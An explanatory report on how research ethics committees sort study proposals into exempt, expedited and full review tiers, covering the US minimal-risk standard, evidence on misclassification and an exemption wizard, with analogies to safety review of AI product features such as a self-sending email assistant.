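# Tiered Safety Review for New AI Features: Lessons from Research Ethics Committees

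## Why review bodies sort proposals before reviewing them

A research ethics committee must approve research on people before the research starts. In the United States, these committees are usually called institutional review boards (IRBs). They sort proposals into tiers by risk, and a proposal's tier determines how closely they review it. Companies that build products on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice about how closely to review each new feature, and they can learn from about five decades of committee practice.

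### Ethics committees and their three routes

The American system grew out of a scandal over a syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began recording how syphilis progresses. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study included 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and did not offer them penicillin when it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The study ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it and an advisory panel called it "ethically unjustified".

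Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. Under the act, organisations had to set up an IRB if they wanted money from the federal health department for biomedical or behavioural research on people, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, most of them at universities. Others are independent of the institutions whose studies they review, and the share of investigational drug research reviewed by these independent IRBs rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

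An IRB has at least five members and can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. Under the current federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, a university's officials may not approve a study that the IRB has not approved.

Under the rule, a study can take one of three routes. Exempt research falls into one of several listed categories, which include many anonymous surveys, and is free from most of the rule's requirements. In expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members check a study without calling a meeting. In full review, a majority of the committee meets, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. For the most part, a study qualifies for expedited review if it poses no more than "minimal risk", which means roughly the risk of daily life or of a routine medical examination. An expedited reviewer may approve a study or ask for changes,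 but only the full committee may reject it, so a reviewer with serious concerns can refer the study to the committee.

These tiers were introduced alongside a large expansion of review. The US health department, then called HEW, proposed that institutions it funded should review research on people regardless of risk, even when the department had not funded the research (HEW, 1979). Because this would send nearly everything to a committee, the department also had to specify what committees could review quickly. It proposed to exempt certain social, economic and educational research, and to either exempt or expedite some surveys and some observation of public behaviour. The department, by then renamed HHS, issued its final regulations in January 1981 (HHS, 1981).

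### An email assistant that learns to send

An AI feature is a product function that relies on an AI model. For example, the first version of an email assistant reads an incoming message and drafts a reply, which the user edits and sends. If the company then lets the assistant send messages by itself, it becomes an agentic feature, meaning one in which the model takes actions, such as sending, buying or deleting, rather than only producing text. The user can fix a bad draft in a few seconds, but may lose a client over a bad message that has already gone out.

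A pre-deployment review is a safety check that a feature must pass before it reaches users. Like an IRB reviewing a study, it stands between the people who want to go ahead and the people who would bear the consequences. The team behind the assistant may have a dozen other changes waiting in the same month, such as a new font, shorter summaries, or support for Portuguese. Before the review itself, somebody has to sort, or triage, these changes by deciding which need ten minutes of review and which need a week.

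### How sorting goes wrong

Sorting can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the table, "harmful" describes a proposal that would hurt people in a way a careful committee would not accept. Committees rightly approve risky studies when the risks are reasonable for what the study may achieve, so a proposal that carries risk is not necessarily harmful in this sense.

| | Light review | Full review |
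|---|---|---|
| **Harmful proposal** | Sorting miss | Correct tier |
| **Harmless proposal** | Correct tier | Over-review |

A sorting miss puts a harmful proposal in too light a tier. Suppose an email team accurately describes a harmful feature as "removes one click from the reply flow", and the company approves it with as little review as a new font. The people best placed to object never see the feature. Over-review is the opposite error, in which a proposal that needs little review gets a deep one. For example, the full panel of five people might spend an afternoon reviewing the font.

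Researchers and engineers complain about over-review as soon as it keeps them waiting, but a sorting miss produces no complaint until somebody gets hurt. Even then there may be no complaint, because the injured person may never learn that a review existed. Anyone who judges a sorting system by the complaints it attracts will therefore hear mostly about over-review.

In a review miss, which the table does not cover, the harmful proposal reaches the right tier but the reviewers approve it anyway. For example, the full panel might spend a day on the tone of the self-sending assistant's messages, never ask whom it may write to, and approve it. Better sorting would not have helped. The organisation would need to improve the reviewers' expertise, the time they have, or the questions on their list. If it records only that "harm got through", it cannot tell whether to fix its sorting or its reviews.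 Little is known about how often either kind of miss happens in research, and GAO found that the responsible federal agencies have not assessed how well IRB reviews protect people.

### The case for sorting

The argument for tiers rests on three premises:

1. Reviewers' time is limited.
2. Risk is unequal across proposals.
3. Someone can recognise the risk before the review takes place.

Limited time is the easiest reason to accept for sorting proposals. HHS relayed a complaint about this in *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), a notice that began a long revision of the federal rule. The complaint was that some IRBs spend considerable time on minimal-risk research, which takes time and resources from studies that could seriously harm someone. HHS wrote only that this diversion "theoretically" leads to inadequate attention for dangerous studies, and it did not point to particular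 harms.

Suppose a committee has 200 hours to review 100 proposals. If it treats them all alike, each gets two hours. If it can identify 90 that need only half an hour each, those take 45 hours, leaving 155 for the ten hardest. Each of those ten then gets 15.5 hours, nearly eight times the two hours it would get under equal treatment.

That gain depends on proposals carrying unequal risk, and few people dispute that they do. In *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* (2023), Anna Wexler and Emily Largent, two ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, class most wearable, noninvasive sensors as minimal risk, and implants and drugs as higher risk. They wrote for engineers who may not know that testing a sensor on their own lab group can require approval. Risk varies just as clearly within one software product, where the same team may produce a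 shorter summary and an assistant that sends messages on its own in the same week.

Official bodies have repeatedly reached the same conclusion. HHS quoted the Institute of Medicine's advice that minimal-risk studies "should be handled diligently, but expeditiously", with the extra time going to high-risk studies. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) recommends an approach tiered to risk for any new research regulation. HHS now plans to go further. It wants to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities", according to a passage quoted by Gill (2026) in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a blog post hostile to the plan. The plan includes wider exemptions for some low-risk studies, and the department concedes that some research would get less oversight as a result, according to בליזובסקי (2026) in *ממשל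 טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם*, a report on an Israeli science site. Any system of tiers involves this trade-off, because it gives some proposals more attention by giving others less. As of October 2026, the plan was a statement of intent without a full text.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the remaining premise, that someone can recognise risk in advance, which is the premise most in doubt. Sorting is somewhat circular, because the purpose of a review is to find out how dangerous a proposal is, and sorting requires a fair guess at the answer before the review begins. That guess has to rest on surface features: the type of procedure, the kind of data, and the applicant's own summary.

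A brief description is often enough to judge a proposal's risk, as with an anonymous survey about breakfast habits. But Wexler and Largent also describe a professor who wants to test an adhesive skin sensor on students in her own course while collecting location data from their phones. The sensor is a noninvasive wearable, which they think would probably count as minimal risk. On a closer reading, though, students may fear for their grades if they decline, the location data could reveal where they live, and the adhesive might irritate their skin. None of these problems would appear on a form that recorded only the type of device.

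The way committees sort proposals in practice gives further reason for doubt. HHS noted in 2011 that critics found some of the lines between categories vague and hard to apply, and that research had shown different IRBs requiring different levels of review for the same study. When two committees put one study in different tiers, at least one of them has probably misjudged it, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Review* concludes, from what it calls limited evidence, that IRBs often choose not to use the exemptions and expedited procedures open to them, and that some never use them. Perhaps those boards distrust their own ability to spot the exceptions, or perhaps they have noticed that reviewing too much doesn't attract bad publicity.

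Suppose the invented committee mistakenly puts a harmful proposal among its 90 light cases. That proposal gets half an hour of review instead of the two hours it would get if every proposal were given equal time. Tiers are therefore worth having only if the people who sort proposals are right often enough, and how often that is depends on how bad the missed harms are.

### Where a product feature differs from a study

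The comparison between an IRB and a company's review panel is useful but has limits, the first of which is legal. The federal rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and defines research as systematic work meant to produce generalisable knowledge. For example, Wexler and Largent do not count a private company's test of an improvement to a consumer product as research. The email assistant, as an ordinary product change, would fall outside the rule however many people it affected. A company that chooses to use an IRB's method to review it has to check which parts still fit.

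The consent requirement fits AI features badly. A researcher must normally explain a study's risks to each participant and obtain agreement, and the IRB checks the explanation (it may waive the requirement in defined circumstances). A user of the email assistant may have clicked through terms of service, but the people who receive its messages have not agreed to anything. IRBs offer little guidance on those recipients, because the criteria for approval concern risks to participants. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper proposing veto powers over military uses of AI, lists IRBs' lack of authority over harm to people outside the study among their main limits. The federal rule also tells IRBs to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds. A company that copied the criteria word for word would examine the assistant's effects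 on its user and overlook its effects on other people.

The number of people exposed also matters. The Tuskegee study involved hundreds of men over forty years, while a popular product can reach millions of users with one update. Suppose ten million people switch on the self-sending assistant, it sends five messages a day for each of them, and one message in a million does real damage. A single user could expect to wait more than 500 years for a damaging message, but there would be about 50 every day across all users. Under the minimal-risk test, reviewers compare the likelihood and severity of a harm with the risks of everyday life, which most naturally means the life of one participant. By that measure the assistant might look safer than crossing the road. A test made for studies can therefore place a feature in a light tier because the risk to each user is small, even when the total harm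 across all users is large.

AI features also change faster than research studies. A study follows a written protocol, and the researcher must get the IRB's approval before altering it, except to remove an immediate hazard. A software team can alter its product every week, so the version approved in March may no longer exist by May. Speed has one advantage for safety, since a company can switch a feature off for everybody within hours, although it cannot recall emails the feature has already sent.

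The last difference is who employs the reviewers. Every IRB must have at least one member with no other tie to the institution, and no member may help review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. Wexler and Largent explain that even well-intentioned researchers may be unable to judge their own work impartially, because they want to publish, win grants or bring a device to market. Product teams have deadlines and sales targets that create similar pressures. When a company reviews its own features, it employs both the people who want to launch them and the people who can stop the launch, and the research rule does not require it to include an outsider. The difference is one of degree, though, because most IRBs are themselves part of the universities whose research they judge. GAO reports that some policymakers also worry that independent boards, which earn their income from reviews,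 may put the number of reviews ahead of their quality.

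## How ethics committees decide what counts as low risk

In the American system, how a study is reviewed depends largely on whether it poses more than "minimal risk". If it does not, it can often skip review by the full committee. The institutional review board (IRB) may also waive informed consent, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) overview of the rules. A committee that wrongly calls a study minimal risk can therefore remove both protections.

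### The definition, part by part

Under the federal rule, a study is minimal risk if the expected "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" are no greater than those people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests.

Reviewers have to consider both the probability of a harm, which is how likely it is, and its magnitude, which is how bad it would be. A blood test almost certainly hurts, but it can count as low risk because the pain is brief and common in routine medical care. A tiny chance of death might also count as low risk if it is no larger than the chance people already face on an ordinary day. Reviewers also have to consider harms that aren't physical. A participant whose answers leak could lose a job, and the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) acknowledges that such harms can be significant.

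Most of the difficulty in applying the definition comes from its comparison with daily life. The same agencies wrote that IRBs struggle partly because nobody has clarified what people "ordinarily" encounter or which tests are "routine". In 2015 they proposed that the health secretary publish a list of activities that count as minimal risk. A strong majority of the about 100 comments supported the idea, but the agencies dropped it from the final rule after some commenters objected that the public had not seen the list. They left the definition unchanged and said they still intended to publish guidance.

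### Whose daily life?

According to *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the federal definition of minimal risk grew out of the work of a national commission on research ethics, which tied minimal risk in paediatric research to the lives and medical check-ups of "healthy children". The federal definition leaves out "healthy" and does not specify whose life it means.

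Suppose a researcher wants to interview teenagers about their neighbourhood while walking through it with them after dark, in an area where shootings are common. Interviews are on the published list of procedures eligible for expedited review, so the tier depends on whether the walk is minimal risk. If "daily life" in the definition of minimal risk means these teenagers' own lives, the walk probably qualifies, because they walk the same streets most evenings, and one reviewer can approve the study. If "daily life" means the life of an average healthy person, the walk is well above the threshold and the study goes to the full committee.

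The first reading, which compares a study's risks with those of the participants' own lives, makes some sense because one more walk changes little for somebody who takes hundreds. But it also means that the more dangerous people's lives are, the more risk a researcher can add with only a light check. In *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010) report that the Institute of Medicine and others take the standard to mean the lives of average, healthy individuals. That reading seems better for choosing a tier. If it turns out to be too strict, the review takes longer, but the committee can still approve the walk.

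An average person's everyday activities, such as reading, driving and playing football, carry very different risks. As examples, Rid and her co-authors choose activities that seem acceptable even when a person gains nothing from them, such as driving to a charity event or playing in a charity basketball game. They acknowledge that the choice of activities is still disputed.

### Expedited review, step by step

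A new study has to pass a two-part test to qualify for expedited review. It must be minimal risk, and it must involve only procedures on a list that HHS (1998) published. The list has nine categories, of which the first seven can apply to new studies. They include small blood samples, noninvasive measurements such as ultrasound, voice and video recordings, and research on behaviour. In practice the review goes roughly as follows:

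1. The reviewer checks that every procedure in the study falls into a listed category.
2. The reviewer considers whether this particular study, with these participants, is more than minimal risk.
3. The reviewer checks for exclusions. Classified research never qualifies. Nor does a study in which identifying the participants could expose them to prosecution, lawsuits, stigma or financial damage, unless safeguards reduce the privacy risk to minimal.
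4. The reviewer applies the same approval criteria that the full committee would use, including the consent requirements.
5. The reviewer approves the study, asks for changes, or passes it up to the full committee.
6. The IRB informs its other members of what the reviewer approved.

A study must pass both parts of the test. A study using x-rays does not fit the list's category for noninvasive measurements, however small the dose. A survey fits a category but could still fail if leaked answers would seriously harm the people who gave them.

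The name "expedited review" is misleading, because the review is not necessarily faster, as Georgetown University's *Expedited Review* warns applicants. On paper, it should also be as thorough as a committee review, and the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences requires the same depth and attention to detail in its own *Expedited Review* (2002, last revised June 2025). The main saving is that fewer people have to read the file and meet.

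A single reviewer can approve a study, but rejecting one requires a meeting of the full committee. This prevents one hostile reviewer from blocking a project. The process is weaker when a reviewer approves a study they should have questioned, because the other members normally hear about it only after the approval, though at UAMS they can open the complete file.

### What the 2018 revision changed

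The revised rule, known as the 2018 requirements, took effect in January 2019. Under the old rule, a listed study could get expedited review only if the reviewer found that it was minimal risk. Now the reviewer presumes that it is, and has to document the reasons for deciding otherwise. A reviewer who can't decide can therefore leave the study in expedited review, while the old rule would have required sending it to the full committee.

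The agencies expected more studies to get expedited review as a result. Some commenters called the new paperwork an unjustified burden. The agencies replied that written reasons could make IRBs more consistent and help the health secretary judge whether the list was still right. That is a fair use for the records, but the requirement creates extra work for reviewers only when they are cautious.

The new presumption is in tension with the old list, whose introduction warns that an activity is not minimal risk "simply because" it appears there. UAMS's 2025 policy still repeats that warning in substance, and so does Georgetown. Reviewers at these universities may therefore be following a stricter instruction than the current rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research* shows that rule unchanged in July 2026.

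The revision also widened the exempt tier and added a check within it called limited IRB review. Previously, a survey could not be exempt if it recorded who the participants were and a leak could seriously harm them. Such a survey can now be exempt if an IRB chair or another designated member finds that the study adequately protects privacy and confidentiality. The reviewer does not have to apply the other approval criteria.

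In her 2020 guide, *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, Walch-Patterson, a member of a hospital system's research protection office, doubts that limited review saves much work. The rule gives little detail on what counts as adequate protection. She writes that if a survey's privacy plan is thin, a reviewer could reasonably ask for more information or move the survey to expedited review and waive consent. HHS published draft answers to common questions in June 2023, but its record of consultations, last reviewed in May 2026, shows no final version.

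The revised rule also ended routine yearly re-review for most expedited studies.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgement

The two parts of the expedited test sort studies in different ways, and the list is the more consistent of the two. For example, the 1998 list allows researchers to take up to 550 millilitres of blood over eight weeks, in no more than two sessions a week, from a healthy, nonpregnant adult who weighs at least 110 pounds. Two committees that read this entry should reach the same answer.

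HHS still posts the list of categories it issued in 1998. Under the revised rule, the health secretary must evaluate the list at least every eight years and consult the public before amending it. HHS's record shows no consultation on the categories since 2007. A federal advisory committee drafted a replacement with 15 categories, which HHS posted in December 2017. The draft would have admitted very small skin biopsies and a dose of radiation about the size of one chest x-ray. It would also have named some mild behavioural experiments on people who had not agreed in advance.

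An outdated list can lead to too much review or too little. If a safe procedure is missing from the list, the study goes to the full committee unnecessarily. The more worrying error occurs when a category is so broad that it includes procedures with new dangers. For example, one category covers voice recordings. In 1998 a leaked recording might have embarrassed the speaker, but today a criminal could use it to imitate the speaker's voice and defraud a relative. The procedure still fits the category, so only the reviewer's judgement of the risk can catch the problem.

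Broad categories also make a list less consistent than it looks. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has noted that the categories are worded briefly and that it is "not always obvious" which studies belong in which.

Judgement can take account of a new danger as soon as a reviewer notices it, but reviewers differ widely. The best-known evidence comes from Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*. In 2002 they telephoned 188 chairs of American IRBs that reviewed research on children, 84 percent of the eligible chairs they tried to reach. They asked each to rate the risk of the same procedures in healthy 11-year-olds. The scale had three levels because the rules for children add a band just above minimal risk. An IRB may approve a study in that band even if it offers the child no benefit, but it may not go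 higher on its own authority. These are some of the ratings:

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1-in-100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

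The single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority of the chairs called minimal risk. The chairs split three ways on allergy skin tests, although these tests are routine in medicine and the definition of minimal risk refers to routine tests. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since about 80 percent of the chairs had served on an IRB for at least six years.

Chairs who said they relied on the federal definition of minimal risk were more likely than others to give several procedures, including the blood draw, a higher risk rating. The chairs also differed over whose life to use as the standard. Six percent called a spinal tap minimal risk for ill children who had already had many, compared with 2 percent for healthy children, a small but statistically significant difference.

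Shah and colleagues argue that many chairs also misjudged the actual danger. They say one rush-hour car trip across town gives a child about a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the same as the drug study that 59 percent of chairs placed in the highest risk band. That figure can't be right for an ordinary trip, because a child who made two such trips a day would have roughly a 1-in-140 chance of dying in a car every year. The chairs who put the drug study in the highest band may have understood everyday risk better than Shah and colleagues suggest.

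California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees*, a news summary of later research, has a similar problem. It puts the chance of accidental death for people aged 15 to 19 at 1 in 100,000 per day. At that rate, about one in 270 of them would die in accidents each year. Anyone who uses the risks of daily life as a standard needs to check both the number and the period it covers.

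Regardless of the car figure, the chairs disagreed about the allergy test, and they cannot all have been right. Still, the survey probably overstates how much real decisions vary, because the chairs answered alone, by telephone, about procedures described in a few words. An IRB has a full protocol and can question the researcher. Some chairs may have imagined a frightened child and others a calm one. The survey is also more than two decades old and covers only research on children, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often IRBs disagree today.

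### Scoring risks instead of guessing them

Rid and colleagues proposed a more systematic method. They list six problems with relying on intuition alone: it ignores data, favours familiar activities, varies between people, sets no clear threshold, hides its reasons, and makes thousands of IRBs repeat the same work. Their method has four steps:

1. List the harms a procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a seven-level scale of magnitude.
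3. Estimate how likely each harm is, from data where possible.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of an equally bad harm from an acceptable everyday activity.

The scale runs from negligible harms (such as mild nausea) through small (a headache), moderate (a simple bone fracture), significant (a torn knee ligament that leaves the joint unstable), major (the loss of a finger) and severe (paraplegia) to catastrophic (such as death). The team refined the scale through meetings and consultations, including a discussion with 43 international experts.

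In a hypothetical example, a committee compares a fitness test with a basketball game. The test breaks a bone in 2 of every 100,000 participants and kills 1 in 100,000. The game breaks a bone in 50 of every 100,000 players and kills 1 in a million. Under this method, the test poses more risk than the game because its death rate is ten times as high, and causing fewer fractures cannot make up for causing more deaths.

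Reviewers using the method must say which harm worries them and how likely they think it is, so a colleague can challenge either point. When four physicians, a nurse and a philosopher independently placed harms on the scale, they rarely disagreed, and when they did, it was usually by no more than one level. That is encouraging, but it was a demonstration with six people, not a trial in ordinary committees. Reviewers must also still judge whether 25 fractures per 100,000 is meaningfully worse than 20.

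The scale has a larger gap for social and economic harms. The paper says reviewers should count them, but it gives no examples because they depend so much on context. A reviewer can look up how often people break bones playing basketball, but it would be much harder to find out how often people lose a friendship or a client on an ordinary day. Those are the harms most likely to follow from a survey leak or a badly judged email.

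Rid and colleagues suggested that designated regional or national committees score common procedures once and publish default ratings, so that every IRB would not have to start from scratch. Local IRBs would then check whether a default suited their circumstances. This would give the consistency of a list while leaving room for judgement, as long as somebody kept the ratings up to date.

### How three other countries draw the line

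Canada also compares research with everyday life, but its *Tri-Council Policy Statement* (2022) specifies the participants' own everyday life, and only the parts of it that relate to the research. This might seem to permit the light tier for the teenagers in the dangerous neighbourhood, so the policy gives committees special obligations to people who live with high levels of risk every day. In delegated review, Canada's counterpart to expedited review, selected reviewers can approve a minimal-risk study, but the full board must review any refusal.

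Australia's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2023) treats a study as lower risk if its foreseeable effects go no further than discomfort, burden or inconvenience. A study with a foreseeable risk of harm is higher risk and goes to a full ethics committee. Unlike the American test, this one doesn't compare a study's risks with those of daily life, so reviewers don't have to argue about whose daily life to use, but they do have to decide where discomfort ends and harm begins. The Australian test is also stricter about rare, serious harms. An American reviewer might accept a remote chance of injury because people run the same chance on the way to work, but an Australian reviewer who could foresee the injury would have to treat the study as higher risk.

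China's trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* (2023) cover research on people as well as work that could endanger public order or the environment. Activities of no more than minimal risk can go through a simplified procedure, in which at least two committee members review the proposal. If they disagree or reach a negative decision, the case goes to a full meeting. China also has a list of work that needs a second review by outside experts, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve safety or health risks. A list like this is useful when a committee already knows about a danger and does not want an individual reviewer to approve the work without close scrutiny.

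### Two hard cases

A criminologist wants to ask 2,000 adults online whether they have ever shoplifted, driven drunk or sold drugs. The survey does not ask for names. Under the US rule, it is exempt if the researcher records the answers in a way that does not readily reveal who gave them, however damaging the answers would be. This makes sense if the survey is truly anonymous, because the police cannot prosecute someone they cannot identify.

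But the survey also asks for each person's age, occupation and postcode, and there may be only one 58-year-old vet in a small town. If these answers identify her, the survey loses the exemption for anonymous data. It also loses the exemption for harmless disclosures, since a leak could expose her to prosecution. It can still be exempt after a limited IRB review of its privacy protections. Before 2018, this version would have needed at least expedited review, or full committee review if its safeguards were too weak.

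The tier therefore depends more on how the researcher handles the data than on the survey's questions. If a form includes the question "Is the survey anonymous?", a researcher who has merely left out the name field may confidently answer yes. A better question is whether someone who knew a participant could pick out that person's answers.

In the second case, which looks even safer, a company and a university want to give a million adults a two-minute puzzle, tell half of them that they did badly, and see who tries again. Since 2018 the rule has exempted "benign behavioural interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. Participants must agree beforehand, and if the study deceives them about its purpose, they must also agree that they may be deceived. The rule does not limit the number of participants.

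If the company adds the puzzle to its app without asking users, the study loses this exemption. It might still get expedited review as research on behaviour. The IRB could also waive consent if the study was minimal risk and met further conditions, for example that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver. The same judgement about risk would then affect both how many people review the study and whether participants are told about it.

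Suppose the false feedback triggers a serious panic attack in one person in 50,000. There would probably be none in a study of 100 people, but about 20 in a study of a million. The risk to each participant is the same in both studies, and both are in the same tier.

This result can reasonably be defended. A million people would also have some panic attacks during two minutes of ordinary life, so the number expected from daily life rises with the size of the study. The assessment of one participant's risk should not depend on how many others take part.

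That defence works for fairness to each participant, but it is a weaker guide to how much time to spend on review. An extra day of scrutiny that prevents half the panic attacks would spare ten people in the large study and almost certainly nobody in the small one. Small errors in the estimated likelihood also matter more at larger scale. Rid and colleagues plotted no likelihood below one in 100 million, assuming that anything rarer was unlikely to affect a judgement. The self-sending email assistant described earlier sends 50 million messages a day, so a harm with a one in 100 million chance per message would still happen about every two days.

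A small trial also cannot show that the puzzle is safe enough for a million people. If the researchers tried it on 300 people and saw no panic attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100 (the usual 95 percent confidence limit), which would mean about 10,000 panic attacks among a million people.

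## Who assigns the tier: applicants, staff or software

The criminologist might not notice that the survey was not really anonymous, but someone who handles privacy questions every week probably would. An applicant, a trained IRB staff member, a committee member and a computer program can therefore assign the same study to different tiers.

American institutions mostly don't let applicants make the final decision. According to HHS training material, the IRB office, or the wider office that oversees research on people, usually decides whether a study needs IRB review at all. Staff at a Texas medical school choose the type of review and can change it later, according to UTMB's *IRB*. At East Tennessee State University, the committee's chair chooses, according to *Levels of IRB Review*.

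| Sorter | What the sorter knows | What a light tier offers | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The project in detail, the rules less well | An earlier start and less paperwork | Somebody else reads the file, or something goes wrong |
| Trained staff | The rules and many past cases, but the project only from the file | A shorter queue | A reviewer moves the study up, or an auditor opens the file |
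| Committee member | The rules, and sometimes the research field | Fewer hours of reviewing | Colleagues question the approval after hearing of it |
| Program | Only the answers or documents it receives | Nothing, though its owners may want speed | Somebody checks a sample of its decisions |

### Letting applicants choose

In self-classification, applicants choose the tier for their own work, usually through a questionnaire. They know things that no form asks about. For example, the engineer who wrote the email assistant's sending function knows whether it can email strangers, which a reviewer might need an hour to find out.

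Applicants also have the most to gain from a light tier. In an interview for *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019), Christine DeLussey, who supervises IRB operations at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, said that investigators generally want the lowest level of oversight. She estimated that about 10 percent of studies are submitted as exempt but don't qualify, most often studies of existing medical records. Erica Heath, a retired IRB director also interviewed for the paper, thought that most such mistakes were honest because the definitions are hard to understand. Some researchers make the opposite mistake and apply for expedited review when their study is exempt.

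DeLussey and Heath could both be right. A researcher who hopes for a light tier may read an ambiguous definition in their own favor without intending to cheat. Clearer questions would reduce the ambiguity, but researchers would still hope for a light tier.

The American Association of University Professors has proposed exempting minimal-risk research on autonomous adults without asking an IRB to confirm the exemption. It made the proposal after analysing 1,100 responses to HHS, many of them complaints about burdensome approval, according to Relias Media's *Give investigators more authority to approve some protocols*. This would save much time on harmless interviews, but it would also let researchers decide what counts as minimal risk, a question on which experienced IRB chairs disagree. AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, holds that whoever decides on an exemption should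 not be directly involved in the study.

### Staff and committee members

A trained sorter has seen hundreds of files and doesn't need the study to start quickly. The sorter's employer may still have an interest in the decision, often in favour of caution. Adrienne Bonilla, an administrator at the University at Albany, told Young that if something goes wrong, "it will be the university in the headlines". She said this fear leads institutions to review studies that the rules would exempt.

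Staff can also help with studies that need no review. Stockdale, who works in an IRB office, says in *Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions* that researchers with exempt studies still come back with questions about consent. Some of those conversations would not happen if a program issued the exemption in ten minutes.

A committee can correct a screener's errors only in the proposals it receives. Screeners in the Israeli military handled 377 research proposals between 2013 and 2015, according to *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*. They waived committee review for 35, turned away 13 as unworkable, and sent 329 to the committee, which found that eight of those had qualified for a waiver. The committee could correct the screeners' excess caution in those eight cases, but it could not catch any mistaken waivers among the 35 proposals it never saw.

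### How often IRBs choose the right tier

The most direct evidence comes from a Veterans Affairs study. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* (Hall, Feske and colleagues, 2020) compared the level of review that 313 IRB-approved protocols had received with the level they should have received under decision charts from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal regulator.

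| Route the study took | Protocols | Agreement with the charts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full review | 140 | 97.8% |
| Expedited review | 113 | 93.8% |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% |

Ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed IRB review, six of them expedited and four by the full committee. The other five mismatches were presumably not research on people, since that is the only category lighter than exempt.

Overall agreement was about 92 percent, but that figure includes the full-review group, where a mistake can only mean too much review because there is no heavier tier. In the exempt group, one study in six had skipped a review it needed. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 28 percent. Hall and colleagues concluded that exempt protocols need more scrutiny, and even the low end of that range would support their conclusion.

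The charts show whether an IRB followed the rules, not whether anyone was harmed. Some of the ten studies in the wrong tier may have been harmless, and only the harmful ones would count as sorting misses.

IRBs can agree much better on a simple study. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one protocol through 14 American hospitals. Nurses carried a pocket card for ten shifts, noted failures in the hospital's everyday operations, and then completed a survey. Twelve hospitals approved the study through expedited review and two sent it to a full board. Twelve wanted written consent and two accepted verbal consent.

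That is closer agreement than the telephone survey of IRB chairs might suggest, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The study posed little risk, and the organisers sent every hospital the same protocol with a template application based on one that a Texas IRB had already approved. One hospital accepted the Texas IRB's approval. No IRB required revisions to the protocol, so the two full-board reviews apparently added little. However, a single easy study can't show how these boards would sort a difficult one.

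Patel and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the Johns Hopkins IRB exempted a study of ways to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in Michigan hospitals. After the patients had taken part and the researchers had published their results, OHRP said that Hopkins and the participating hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent. OHRP's list of its findings against institutions (2009) includes other non-exempt research that went ahead without the required review.

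### The exemption wizard

A program can apply the same questions to every applicant at any hour. In 2015 federal agencies proposed a web-based tool that would decide whether a study was exempt. The final rule did not require one, partly because no such tool was in wide use.

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions, was already testing a "wizard", a questionnaire built from OHRP's decision charts. Between 2014 and 2017 the partnership collected 542 cases from 10 volunteer universities. An investigator put each study through the wizard and the university's IRB reviewed it independently, according to the developers' article *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, published by the Association for Psychological Science. The wizard's result was compared with a staff member's decision, according to Temple University's *IRB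 Wizard*. Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire.

The wizard flagged roughly 30 percent of cases for closer review because they involved, for example, children, prisoners or a teacher studying her own students. It flagged another 120 because the investigators seemed to misunderstand the federal definitions of "research" and "human subjects". It reached a decision on the remaining 264 cases, about half the total. Its decision matched the IRB's in 81 percent of those, or about two in five of all cases.

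A program that can decline to assign a tier is much safer than one that must always choose. Its measured accuracy is also higher, because the calculation leaves out the difficult cases it declines.

The wizard and the IRBs disagreed on about 50 cases. The developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94 percent without two kinds of disagreement. In at least ten cases, the university required more review than the federal rules did, and leaving those out seems fair. In up to 23 others, investigators had misunderstood the exempt categories. Those should probably count, because a self-service form has to work for people who make that mistake. Adjusting for only the ten cases brings agreement to about 85 percent.

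The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. The 81 percent figure would be the same whether all 40 had delayed researchers by a few unnecessary weeks or had let studies skip a review they needed. In the ten cases where university policy was stricter, the wizard was more lenient than the IRB, though apparently within federal rules. The developers do not report how many of the other errors were too lenient and how many too strict.

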